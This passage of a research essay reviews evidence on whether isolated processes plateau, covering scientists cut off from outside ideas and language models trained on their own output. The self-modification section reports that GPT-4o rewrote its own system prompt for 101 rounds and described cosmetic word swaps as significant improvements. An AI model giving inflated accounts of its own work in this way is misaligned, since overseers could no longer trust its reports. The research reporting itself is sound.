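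Philosophers have begun to answer such criticisms. *Rebooting the singularity* defends the possibility of rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme scenarios are very unlikely, but argues that self-improvement could still change AI systems enough in a short time to affect their safety. Thorstad's arguments are stronger against infinite growth in 18 months than against this more modest claim. Except for those about bottlenecks and physical limits, his arguments imply slower progress rather than a plateau.

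### Theories that nobody has thought of

A process can also go wrong while it still seems to be making progress. Scientists, for example, often accept a theory because it beats every rival they can think of. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that they have repeatedly failed to think of rivals that fitted the evidence equally well, including some that later scientists accepted. He called this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

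One of his cases is the nineteenth-century biologist August Weismann, who wanted to explain how a single egg produces both skin and muscle. Weismann proposed that the hereditary material divides as the embryo grows, so that each kind of cell receives only the part it needs. According to Stanford, Weismann never considered that every cell might keep all of the material, with different kinds of cell using different parts, which is roughly what biologists believe today.

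More careful comparison would not have helped, because it only ranks the theories already on the list. Suppose a scientist starts with three theories that seem equally likely, and the observed data had a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the first, 1 in 100,000 under the second and 1 in a million under the third. By the rules of probability, the scientist should now be 98.9% confident in the first theory, even if a fourth that nobody has thought of would have made the data nearly certain. The scientist might notice that the data were improbable even under the first theory, but this warning is easy to miss because any detailed set of data is improbable under almost every theory.

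If Stanford is right, the evidence Weismann needed to take the alternative seriously was already available, so he lacked an idea, not an observation. Even so, an experiment strongly pushed biologists toward the alternative. In 1891 Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a complete, smaller larva. That would be surprising if each cell had received only half of the plan.

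Science today has far more people than in Weismann's time, and a larger community should miss fewer alternatives. Stanford has answered that peer review and competition for grants make modern scientists more cautious about unusual ideas. A closed process is even more prone to missing alternatives, since it considers only those its own generator produces.

### A civilization that settles on a mistake

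Errors may be even harder to find in philosophy, where no experiment can show that an answer is wrong. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the long-term future, worries that a civilization with unlimited time to deliberate could settle permanently on a mistaken view. He suspects that competition is part of the reason people reason as well as they do. Societies with poor methods of finding the truth risked conquest or poverty, so they had a reason to adopt better ones. If AI kept everyone safe and rich, standards of reasoning might change as fashions do, with nothing to correct them.

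The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is more optimistic than Dai. He guessed that humanity would lose about 10% of the value of its future through mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% through mistakes that are harder to avoid. Dai guessed more than 50%. Christiano saw little historical evidence that societies get worse at reasoning and never recover. Dai agreed that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, but nobody could have it without seeing the far future. Neither guess is based on measurement, but the mechanism Dai describes is plausible, because competition gives a society feedback that does not depend on its own beliefs.

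He has suggested that a civilization with plenty of computing power could simulate thousands of varied civilizations and see which philosophical conclusions they reach. To avoid being persuaded by a bad argument, it would first use simple programs to collect statistics, such as how many civilizations believe they have solved ethics and how many different solutions they have found. It would decide which arguments were safe to read only after seeing these statistics. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked why anyone who trusted an AI to select good reasoning from the simulations would not trust it to do the reasoning itself.

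The simulations would not be outside input, because the civilization would have produced them. They could still help, much as separate groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment found solutions that fully connected groups missed. How much they help depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of 1,000 simulated civilizations has a 40% chance of getting it wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority will almost never be wrong. If they all make the same mistakes because their designers passed those mistakes on, the majority will be wrong 40% of the time, and adding a million more civilizations will not change that. Lenat had seen the same limit in programs that experiment only in simulators. Disagreement among the civilizations would at least give their creators a reason to be less confident, but if they all agreed, the creators could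 not tell whether the answer was right or a mistake they had built into every simulation.

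## From 2010: what happened when outside knowledge was cut off or let in

Wars, borders and deaths have sometimes cut scientists off from outside ideas or suddenly exposed them to new ones. In 2010 economists published two studies of such events. Fabian Waldinger found that doctoral students in Germany did worse after the Nazi regime drove out their eminent professors. Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues found that the coauthors of leading life scientists published less after those scientists died.

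Economists call events like these natural experiments. They change the outside input of some people but not of similar people, for reasons that have little to do with how the work was going. Case histories lack this comparison group. For example, papers that cite the most influential recent research are more likely to become influential themselves, but according to a column on VoxEU, this may only reflect networks of highly productive scientists who mostly cite each other, such as the physicists behind quantum mechanics. These scientists might have written important papers whatever they read.

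Suppose a war cuts off one group of scientists from foreign journals, and their output falls from ten papers a year to six. Over the same years, a second group that never used those journals falls from ten papers a year to nine. If we use the second group's drop of one paper to estimate the war's general disruption, we can attribute the other three papers the first group lost to losing the journals. This estimate is valid only if the two groups' output would have changed by the same amount had the first group kept its access.

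### Scientists cut off by the First World War

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines how the First World War cut scientists off from outside knowledge. The Allies and the Central Powers, led by Germany, stopped exchanging most of their research in 1914, and Allied scientists then boycotted the other side until 1926. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard's library before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 days in the early 1920s.

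Citations to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85% relative to citations to research from the scientist's own country. Citations to the enemy's prewar papers did not fall in the same way, so scientists probably didn't know about the newer papers, rather than refusing to cite the enemy.

Some fields relied more on enemy research than others. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research were to work from the enemy side, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. Iaria and his colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. Their estimate implies that, relative to the biologists, the biochemists published 33% fewer papers a year in top journals after 1914. The standard error is consistent with a fall of about 9% to 57%.

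The war could have hurt these scientists in other ways, but the result held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons, and when they allowed for each country's war deaths. They also collected more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died in unusual numbers. Scientists who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries seemed to lose about half as much output as those who had relied on enemy research, but the data could not firmly distinguish the two losses.

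The best foreign work seems to have mattered most. Losing access to the most-cited 1% of research did about twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3%. The war reduced the biochemists' outside input and slowed their work, but they kept publishing because they still had their laboratories and their American colleagues.

The output of the scientists who had lost the most had not recovered by 1930, four years after the boycott ended. This suggests that restoring a missing input does not always restart progress at once. But the study followed only people who already held university posts in 1914, and younger scientists may have caught up faster.

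### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

The collapse of the Soviet Union had the opposite effect on American mathematics. For most of seventy years, the Soviet government had restricted its scientists' travel, letters and foreign publications. In 1936 the mathematician Nikolai Luzin was accused in a political campaign of saving his best results for foreign journals, and afterwards Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely at home. The two countries specialized in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every one by Americans, but only 0.06 on statistics. After the collapse, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States.

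Some Americans benefited immediately. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Then he asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on problems like it. He told *The New York Times* in 1990 that together they would be able to solve it.

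Much Soviet research had been available in English for decades, but Americans often didn't read it. In 1962 NASA announced that a satellite had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had found it in 1959, and two Soviet journals had reported it in English translation before NASA's announcement. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American mathematicians cited old Soviet papers about 40% more than the earlier trend predicted. Outside input can therefore be available but go unused until someone draws attention to it, much as Gick and Holyoak's participants ignored a useful story until the experimenters mentioned it.

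*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) tested whether the newcomers made American mathematicians more productive. It compared Americans who worked in the same fields as the Soviets with Americans who worked in different ones. After 1992, the yearly output of an American whose mix of fields exactly matched the Soviet one fell by about 0.13 papers relative to that of an American whose mix was unrelated to it. Over 17 years that is 2.2 papers, or about a third of the 6.8 that an average American published. Among the quarter of Americans whose fields most resembled the Soviet mix, the number of papers in the most-cited 10% also fell, by nearly a fifth.

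Experienced Soviet émigrés took some of the available jobs and journal space, and young Americans in the same fields became much more likely to stop publishing. Competition for jobs and journal space can explain this without the Soviet ideas being useless or harmful. The number of full-time mathematics faculty at American universities that grant doctorates barely grew, from 6,008 to 6,147 in four years. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in, and all refused.

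The totals fit this explanation. Borjas and Doran used the Americans' earlier careers to predict that this group would publish 9,482 papers a year from 1992 to 1999. The Americans published 8,875, and the émigrés published another 371. The combined total was 236 short of the prediction, within the margin of error. If academic jobs and journal pages limit how many papers researchers in a field can publish, the number of papers can't show how much they have learned.

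Borjas and Doran checked whether the quality of the work rose as well as the quantity. Citations to the combined output were slightly higher than predicted, but the difference could easily be chance. Americans who wrote papers with an émigré avoided the fall in highly cited papers but did not publish more of them than before. These Americans may have been stronger mathematicians to begin with.

Émigrés had a more positive effect in a field where the number of posts mattered less. In 2014 Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger studied Jewish chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States. Patents by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields, compared with the fields of other German chemists. Most of the increase came from inventors new to these fields.

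### Fields whose leading scientist died

A leading scientist can keep outside ideas away without trying to. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines the physicist Max Planck's claim that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. The study covers 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research, at an average age of 61.

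They used a program that finds papers on similar subjects to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked. For comparison, they chose 31,142 subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. They matched the two groups using papers that had appeared in the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations and an eminent author of about the same age.

After a scientist died, their former collaborators published less in the subfield, while everyone else published more, by 8.6% on average in an earlier version of the paper by Azoulay and colleagues. The increase came from people who had worked in other fields, not from the dead scientist's established rivals. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

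Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge the eminent scientists. The scientists do not seem to have kept others out by controlling money, since fewer than 1% of them sat on the panels that review federal grant applications. A dead scientist's collaborators could sometimes still discourage newcomers, particularly if the collaborators held influential positions or belonged to a close-knit group.

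This is good evidence that outsiders can change a field's direction, but not that the fields had reached a plateau. Activity in both sets of subfields peaked about two years before the death, or the matching date, and then declined, more slowly where the leader had died. But the peak may partly result from how the study defined a subfield, because it looked for papers similar to ones published in the previous five years.

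### Counties that lost their saloons

People also get ideas from casual conversation, which the economist Michael Andrews studied in *Bar Talk*. Many American states banned alcohol before national Prohibition began in 1920. The state bans closed saloons, where men met and talked, in "wet" counties but didn't affect "dry" counties, which had already banned alcohol. After a state ban, the wet counties produced 8 to 18% fewer patents a year relative to the dry ones.

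Patents by women, who seldom went to saloons, fell less than men's. This suggests that the lost conversations mattered, not just any damage to the local economy from losing the breweries and bars. The effect was largest in the first three years, and then patenting recovered. People found new ways to meet, worked with different partners and invented in different areas.

In this case, the loss of contact slowed invention only for a while, and people replaced the lost contact themselves. Their conversations gave each inventor outside input, but when both people lived in the same town, the input did not come from outside the town.

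### Ideas that cost more

Humanity as a whole has to get its outside input from nature, since it has no outside experts to hire or foreign journals to read. Some observations of nature have become very expensive. Röntgen discovered X-rays with equipment that fitted in an ordinary laboratory, while physicists needed a 27-kilometer collider to find the Higgs boson in 2012, 48 years after theorists had proposed it.

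In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity, which they defined as the growth rate of some useful quantity divided by the number of researchers working to increase it. They estimated the number of researchers from research spending and wages. Forecasters of AI research now use similar measures.

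Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. It is the source of the 18-fold fall in chip research productivity that Thorstad cites, which is about 6.8% a year and reflects an 18-fold rise in the number of researchers. They found that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halved about every 13 years.

To see how far this is from a plateau, suppose the chip industry had never hired more researchers after 1971, and that productivity falls only because of the progress already made. On these figures, the number of transistors after *t* years would be the starting number multiplied by

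(1 + 0.068*t*)^5.1.

| | Transistors in 2014, relative to 1971 | Time to double in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | about 3 million times | 2 years |
| No increase in researchers | about 1,000 times | about 8 years |

The formula has the same form as the power law fitted to the fitness of Lenski's bacteria, so it has no maximum. Real chips have physical limits, so the formula would eventually fail, but we can't tell when from the falling productivity.

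Chip designers' productivity fell even though they had plenty of outside input, both from testing their designs on real silicon and from engineers at other companies. So when a closed AI system slows down, that alone doesn't show that a lack of outside input is the cause. The system may have already made the easier discoveries.

The number of researchers is also an imperfect measure of effort. If an industry hires its most talented people first, 18 times as many researchers will bring less than 18 times as much ability. Some will duplicate one another's work.

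In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Teresa Fort and colleagues (2025) questioned whether a shortage of ideas explains slow growth across the whole economy. They followed American firms' patents over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen, with little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents. They also found that the part of firms' growth unrelated to patents had fallen. Slow economic growth may therefore have other causes. However, companies also patent for legal and commercial reasons, so more patents need not mean more ideas.

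### Fields too large to follow

A field can also slow down because nobody can read everything in it. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published about 100,000. In large fields, the list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year.

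Chu and Evans argued that researchers who face too many new papers rely on well-known ones. A good new idea may then go unnoticed because few people have time to discuss it. If so, publishing more papers would make the problem worse, and adding more researchers might too. AI tools could also worsen it, since scientists who use them publish more papers on a narrower range of topics.

The study can't establish that large fields stop progressing. A paper can stay at the top of the list because it is correct and useful, and fields may grow large only after their main discoveries. If crowding is the cause, though, a field could improve without outside input by splitting into smaller, partly connected groups like those in Derex and Boyd's experiment.

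### The dispute over disruptive research

In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported a broader decline, using a score based on what later papers cite. A later paper counts as +1 if it cites the original but none of the original's references, because the original seems to have replaced what came before. It counts as −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. The score is the average of these values. If five later papers count as +1, three as −1 and two as 0, the score is (5 − 3)/10, or 0.2.

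Park and his colleagues calculated this score for 45 million papers, using citations from the five years after publication. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score fell by more than 90% in every broad area of science.

In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that faulty records had caused most of the fall. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't record later papers as citing those references, so the paper scores 1 once it is cited. Suppose 20% of papers from 1945 and 2% of papers from 2010 have no recorded references, and all other papers score 0. The average falls from 0.2 to 0.02, a drop of 90%, even though science hasn't changed. When Holst and colleagues removed the papers with no recorded references, most of the decline disappeared.

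Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a clear decline remained even with their critics' data and exclusions. They pointed out that the critics' database had nearly three times as many papers without references as their own. But a statistically clear decline could still be much smaller than 90%. The score could also have fallen because reference lists have become longer, which makes a later paper more likely to cite both the original and one of its references.

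Even the original study found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents each year had stayed roughly constant while the total grew enormously. On that evidence, such work has become a smaller share of research but has not stopped. If missing references inflated the early counts more than the later ones, the true number may have risen.

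## From 2022: language models trained on their own output

A language model that trains only on its own output is more isolated than the scientists whom the First World War cut off from foreign journals, although it was first trained on a large amount of human writing.

Researchers call this method self-training. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each of a set of questions.
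2. An evaluator chooses which answers to keep.
3. Training adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write answers like those.
4. The adjusted model starts again at step 1.

Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced an influential version called STaR in 2022. They gave a model multiple-choice questions about everyday life, had it write out its reasoning, and kept the reasoning for training only if it led to the right answer. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the right answer and had it write reasoning that led to it. The trained model answered 72.5% of new questions correctly. The same model scored 60.0% when trained on the right answers alone, and a model 30 times larger scored 73.0% when trained that way. The researchers repeated the loop until the score stopped rising.

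STaR used a human-written answer key as its evaluator. The key was part of the endowment because it was there from the start, but it contained knowledge that the model lacked. Many systems described as self-improving have similar help. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a repeating loop that runs without continuing human supervision. The loop can include teacher models and separate checkers, so a system can meet this definition without being a closed process.

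### Models that review their own answers

In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues tested how well a model could find its own mistakes without an answer key. GPT-4 solved 95.5% of a sample of grade-school math problems. When they told it to review its answers and correct any errors, its score fell to 91.5%, and then to 89.0% after a second review.

Some earlier studies reported that models could correct themselves, but the researchers used the right answers to decide when the model should stop. With that help, the older GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on the same kind of problem. The model tried again only after a wrong answer, so a second try couldn't lower its score.

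Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, explain that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the generator. If the model never learned a fact, it can't supply that fact when reviewing its own answer. Running a program or searching for information avoids this problem, although a model may still misunderstand why its program failed. Having several copies of a model debate an answer helps only if the copies make different mistakes.

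Chen and colleagues describe the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three companies criticized and rewrote their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each rewrite fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round made the answers start changing again. But the study measured how much the answers changed, so some of the decline may have come from answers that needed no more work.

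These weaknesses were not permanent. Companies later trained models on problems with checkable answers, and those models often review their work and fix mistakes. They learned this from an independent checker's verdicts.

### The gap between generating and verifying

Recognizing a good answer is often easier than producing one, and self-training without an answer key depends on this difference. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Yuda Song and colleagues measured it as the generation–verification gap, the rise in a model's average score when the model filters its own answers.

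Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gets 40 right and makes 60 mistakes, of which it can detect 30. Removing those 30 leaves 70 answers, of which 40, or 57%, are right, so the gap between accuracy before and after filtering is 17 percentage points. Suppose training then raises the model's accuracy to 57% before filtering. It can't detect any of its remaining mistakes, so filtering again removes nothing and the gap is zero.

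Song and colleagues found that the gap did shrink to almost nothing within a few rounds. The gap was larger in models originally trained with more computing power. There was hardly any gap for factual questions, because recognizing the right answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. The evaluator limits how far a model can improve in this kind of loop, just as the gauge that misread position 8 limited the climber.

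Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability, with proof checkers at the top and a model's confidence in its own answers at the bottom. They observe that systems with more reliable evaluators have shown stronger self-improvement, but they describe this as a pattern in the studies they read rather than a measured law. Researchers keep using the less reliable evaluators because they work on far more tasks.

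### Training without any selection

Without an evaluator, self-training can make a model worse, a decline that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on text written by the previous one. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

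The rarest content in the original text disappears first. Suppose one sentence in 100 mentions a certain bird, and the first model, mentioning it at the same rate, writes 100 sentences to train the second. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the bird. In that case the second model can't learn about the bird from that text, and neither can the models that come after it.

Shumailov and colleagues mostly replaced the old text with new text in each generation. In the same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that keeping the original data, and adding the generated text to it, prevents collapse. In a simple statistical model, if the first generation has an error of *E*, the error after *n* generations is

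*nE* if each generation replaces the data,

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)*E*, at most, if all the data are kept.

The second sum never exceeds 1.65, however many generations there are. Their experiments with language and image models were consistent with this. The original data are part of the endowment, so a process can avoid collapse without outside input. But this only keeps the model from deteriorating and does not improve it.

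*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* gives a formula for how much original data a loop needs. If a share α of each generation's training data comes from the original source, then 1 − α of the previous generation's distortion remains. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the first model's distortion is left after 99 generations, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half of it always remains. The share can therefore fall towards zero without harm if it falls slowly enough. This partly answers how little outside signal a loop needs, but only for a loop meant to reproduce a fixed source. The formula also leaves out the random losses in the bird example.

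The same work argues that a model trained to reproduce its own output perfectly would stay the same, and that any change needs a separate test before it can count as an improvement. In its experiments, closed self-training stayed nearly flat, while runs with an external check reached an accuracy of about 0.99. Adding a check made the difference, which is consistent with a fault in the evaluator causing the plateau. But accuracy that close to perfect suggests that the check could settle the task almost completely, and few open research questions can be settled that way.

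A loop can lose variety even without further training. In 2025 Arend Hintze and colleagues had one model draw a picture from a description and another describe the result, which became the description for the next picture. They ran 700 of these loops for 100 rounds each, starting from varied descriptions. The pictures converged on about a dozen stock scenes, such as a lighthouse in a storm or a grand interior, which presumably reflect what the models had seen most often in training. Nothing in the loop rewarded originality, so the experiment shows where the generators drift without selection. Novelty search, which selects for difference, might have kept the pictures varied.

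### Adding ability or making rare successes common

Reinforcement learning uses wrong answers as well as right ones. The model answers a question many times, a checker marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives the model new abilities or only makes it succeed more often at things it could already do occasionally.

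They test this with a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. If each answer is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model with a 2% success rate on a problem has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries, because 0.98^100 is about 0.13. A model that scores low on one try may therefore still be able to solve the problem.

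Training can improve one measure and worsen the other. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes a model much better at the first but worse at the second.

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 93% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 55% |

Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in several families of models on math, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems than their starting models when each had one try per problem, but fewer when each had many. On one set of problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 tries. The range of problems a model could solve narrowed as training went on, but learning from a stronger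 model's answers widened it.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) replied with ProRL, training a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of tasks and taking measures to keep its answers from becoming too uniform. On some tasks, the trained model did better than the starting model however many tries each was given, and it solved problems that the starting model had never solved. These included graph-coloring puzzles, in which connected points must have different colors, that were larger than any in its training.

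Whether a model seems unable to solve a problem depends on how many times it has tried. According to *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a model that fails a problem 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 2.3%. That makes it hard to prove that training has created an ability from nothing.

The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. Suppose a problem has five steps and a model gets each one right 2% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 300 million tries, so in practice never. If training on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will solve the whole problem 59% of the time. Making rare successes on single steps common can therefore let a model solve a new problem, much as POET's walkers crossed hard courses after learning on other ones.

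### Models that write their own problems

A model that trains on a fixed set of problems eventually has little left to learn from them. Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2025) addressed this with Absolute Zero, in which one model writes problems and solves them. It writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples.

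The model earns a reward for writing problems that are hard but possible. If it solves a problem in one of eight tries, the reward is 7/8. If it solves the problem every time or never, the reward is zero. Zhao and colleagues supplied no human-written problems for this training, and the model still improved at both mathematics and programming. The computer checked answers exactly by running the programs, so Absolute Zero had much the same advantage that AlphaGo Zero had from the rules of Go.

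R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced later that year, has no such checker. One copy of a model writes math problems, and another answers each one several times. The system treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards the first copy for problems on which the second gives that answer about half the time. Math scores rose over three rounds, and the first copy kept supplying suitable problems. But as the problems got harder, the share of supposedly correct answers that really were correct fell from 79% to 63%, so the system became less reliable at judging answers to the problems the model most needed to learn from.

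### Gains that shrank despite an exact checker

In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) tested whether an exact checker is enough. A four-billion-parameter model received two examples of a text change, such as "Ada Lovelace" becoming "Lovelace, A.", and had to write a program that made the same change to other text. Strozzi generated the tasks from random programs, so a computer could check every answer, and no larger model helped at any stage.

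The model went through two rounds of STaR, and Strozzi ran the experiment four times. On the easier tasks, the share solved within eight tries rose by an average of 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On the harder tasks, it rose by 5.1 and then 2.8. The table gives the results from one of the four runs.

| | Easier tasks, 8 tries | Easier tasks, 64 tries | Harder tasks, 8 tries | Harder tasks, 64 tries |
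|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

In all four runs, the starting model was better with 64 tries. Strozzi calls this amplification, meaning that training made existing abilities easier to use. Compounding would have meant gains that grew from round to round, or a trained model that solved more in eight tries than the starting model could in 64.

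The limit came from the generator, not the evaluator, which accepted only programs that worked. The model could learn only from programs it found. For about 11% of tasks, the starting model found in 64 tries a program that fitted the two examples, but none that also worked on the rest.

Some of the loss may have come from Strozzi's training method. Each round used only the programs from that round, and research on model collapse suggests that keeping the earlier ones would have preserved more variety. Two rounds are also too few to establish a plateau. Strozzi adds that rewarding only correct programs does not encourage exploration, so other kinds of training might do better.

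### Logic puzzles with true and self-made verdicts

The evaluator matters more when a model has to judge its own answers. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Bob were telling the truth, Ann would be a knight, but then her statement about him would be false. So Bob is a knave and Ann is a knight.

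Qi and colleagues trained three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with up to eight. In the closed version, the model answered each puzzle, judged its own answers several times, and learned to prefer the ones it had judged correct. In some runs it also revised answers it had judged wrong. The other version checked the answers against the true solutions instead.

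| Parameters | Before training | Best closed result | With true verdicts | Share of the gain that closed training achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |

The closed results are slightly overstated because each is the best of several settings. Even so, the largest model's own verdicts were almost as useful as the true ones. The smallest model often changed right answers to wrong ones when it revised them.

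The model with four billion parameters was trained for more rounds, which made the test clearer. After two closed rounds it scored 43.3%. A third closed round left it between 40.4% and 44.1%, depending on how confident the model had to be before it accepted a verdict. A third round with true verdicts raised it to 52.6%. Since improvement had nearly stopped and only the verdicts differed between the two kinds of third round, this is good evidence that the evaluator was limiting the improvement.

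But the text of each puzzle determines its solution, so the model was not missing information about the world. A short program can check every possibility, since eight people allow only 256. A model that had such a program from the start would not have needed outside verdicts.

Better verdicts may not remove every limit. Closed training raised the model's score on one try but barely changed its pass@32, which fits the view that training made the model more likely to solve problems it could already solve sometimes. The closed method also helped less with ordinary mathematics, where the same model gained only 1.6 points on a standard test. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not reliably tell sound arguments from plausible but faulty ones.

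They also tried the released Absolute Zero models on the puzzles. These solved 5.1% and 8.5%, compared with 18.1% for a model of the same size trained to follow instructions. The models started from different points, so the comparison can't show that writing its own problems made a model worse at logic. But it suggests that skill at programming puzzles does not automatically carry over to other reasoning.

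### Checking gains against an untrained model

Small improvements can also be measurement noise. Xu and colleagues tested a model with eight billion parameters twice on the same 200 math problems, with no training in between, using one answer per problem. The model appeared to have forgotten nine problems and learned six. On a harder set, with 128 answers per problem, it solved seven of the 25 problems it had failed the first time.

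To measure real gains, the researchers combined eleven tests of the untrained model, for a total of 1,408 answers to each of 60 competition problems. The model had solved 22 of the problems at most five times each. The researchers then trained copies of the model for three rounds and counted how many of these 22 the copies became measurably better at solving.

| Who wrote the training answers | How the answers were selected | Change in average score | Rarely solved problems improved, of 22 |
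|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Majority vote | −1.5 to +3.3 points | 0 to 2 |
| The model itself | Known right answers | +1.8 points | 2 |
| A larger model | Known right answers | +13.0 to +15.8 points | 8 to 11 |

The last two rows used the same evaluator, the same questions and similar amounts of training data. The main difference was which model wrote the answers, so the limit here was in the generator, and outside ideas eased it. But outside ideas did not clearly help with the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved. Training on the larger model's answers improved results on five of them, and self-training did so on two, a difference that could be chance.

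Average scores can also rise while a model gets worse at some problems. On another set of 1,163 problems, STaR raised the average by 5.6 points, but the model no longer reliably solved 106 problems that it had solved before. A model without STaR training would typically appear to lose about eight.

In one reinforcement-learning run, the evaluator did not detect a much worse failure. Between two rounds, the model's majority vote, which was used as the training signal, rose from 77.9% to 85.1% correct, while its answers to the test problems were breaking down into endless repetition. The share of answers that ran on until they were cut off rose from 47% to 96%.

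### Revising without a measure of success

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model wrote a draft, tried it in test conversations, and decided whether to adopt it, reject it or stop. Some models had instructions to improve themselves, but no one told them what counted as better.

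One run with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, continued for 101 rounds without stopping. The prompt stayed between about 200 and 300 words long, while roughly 30% of its distinct words changed in a typical round. The fiftieth version had the same eight sections as the forty-ninth, with words such as "enhanced" changed to "unbounded," but GPT-4o's output described it as a significant improvement. Stroganov found no measurable change in behavior from these edits.

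Across all 54 runs, GPT-4o rejected only 3.6% of its drafts, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 71.6% and always decided to stop, usually within three rounds. Claude also ran about five times as many test conversations per round. The difference suggests that GPT-4o's evaluator was too lenient. But Claude also judged its own drafts, so its decision to stop doesn't prove that it had found the best prompt. Without a stated measure of success, the results can't show whether either model had reached a plateau.

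A process can test its evaluator without an answer key. In *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged a model's answers, for example by removing something the question had asked for. They scored evaluators on how well they preferred the undamaged version, and kept the one whose lowest score across the types of damage was highest. As the model worked, the system proposed new evaluators and tested them in the same way.

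Judges preferred the resulting answers to the model's ordinary ones 59% of the time in a test with an eight-billion-parameter model, where 50% would mean no difference. The gain is modest, and the system had outside input, because answers from a larger model helped determine which qualities to test. An evaluator chosen in this way can also miss faults that nobody thought to introduce.

### Larger models and longer runs

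Most of these experiments used models with at most 12 billion parameters and ran only two or three rounds, while the leading systems are far larger and train for much longer. The evaluator's limits may matter less in a larger model, because both the generation–verification gap and the value of a model's own verdicts on logic puzzles grew with model size. But Qi and colleagues found that even a model with 27 billion parameters had trouble checking the puzzles, and none of these experiments shows how well a leading model can judge an open research question.

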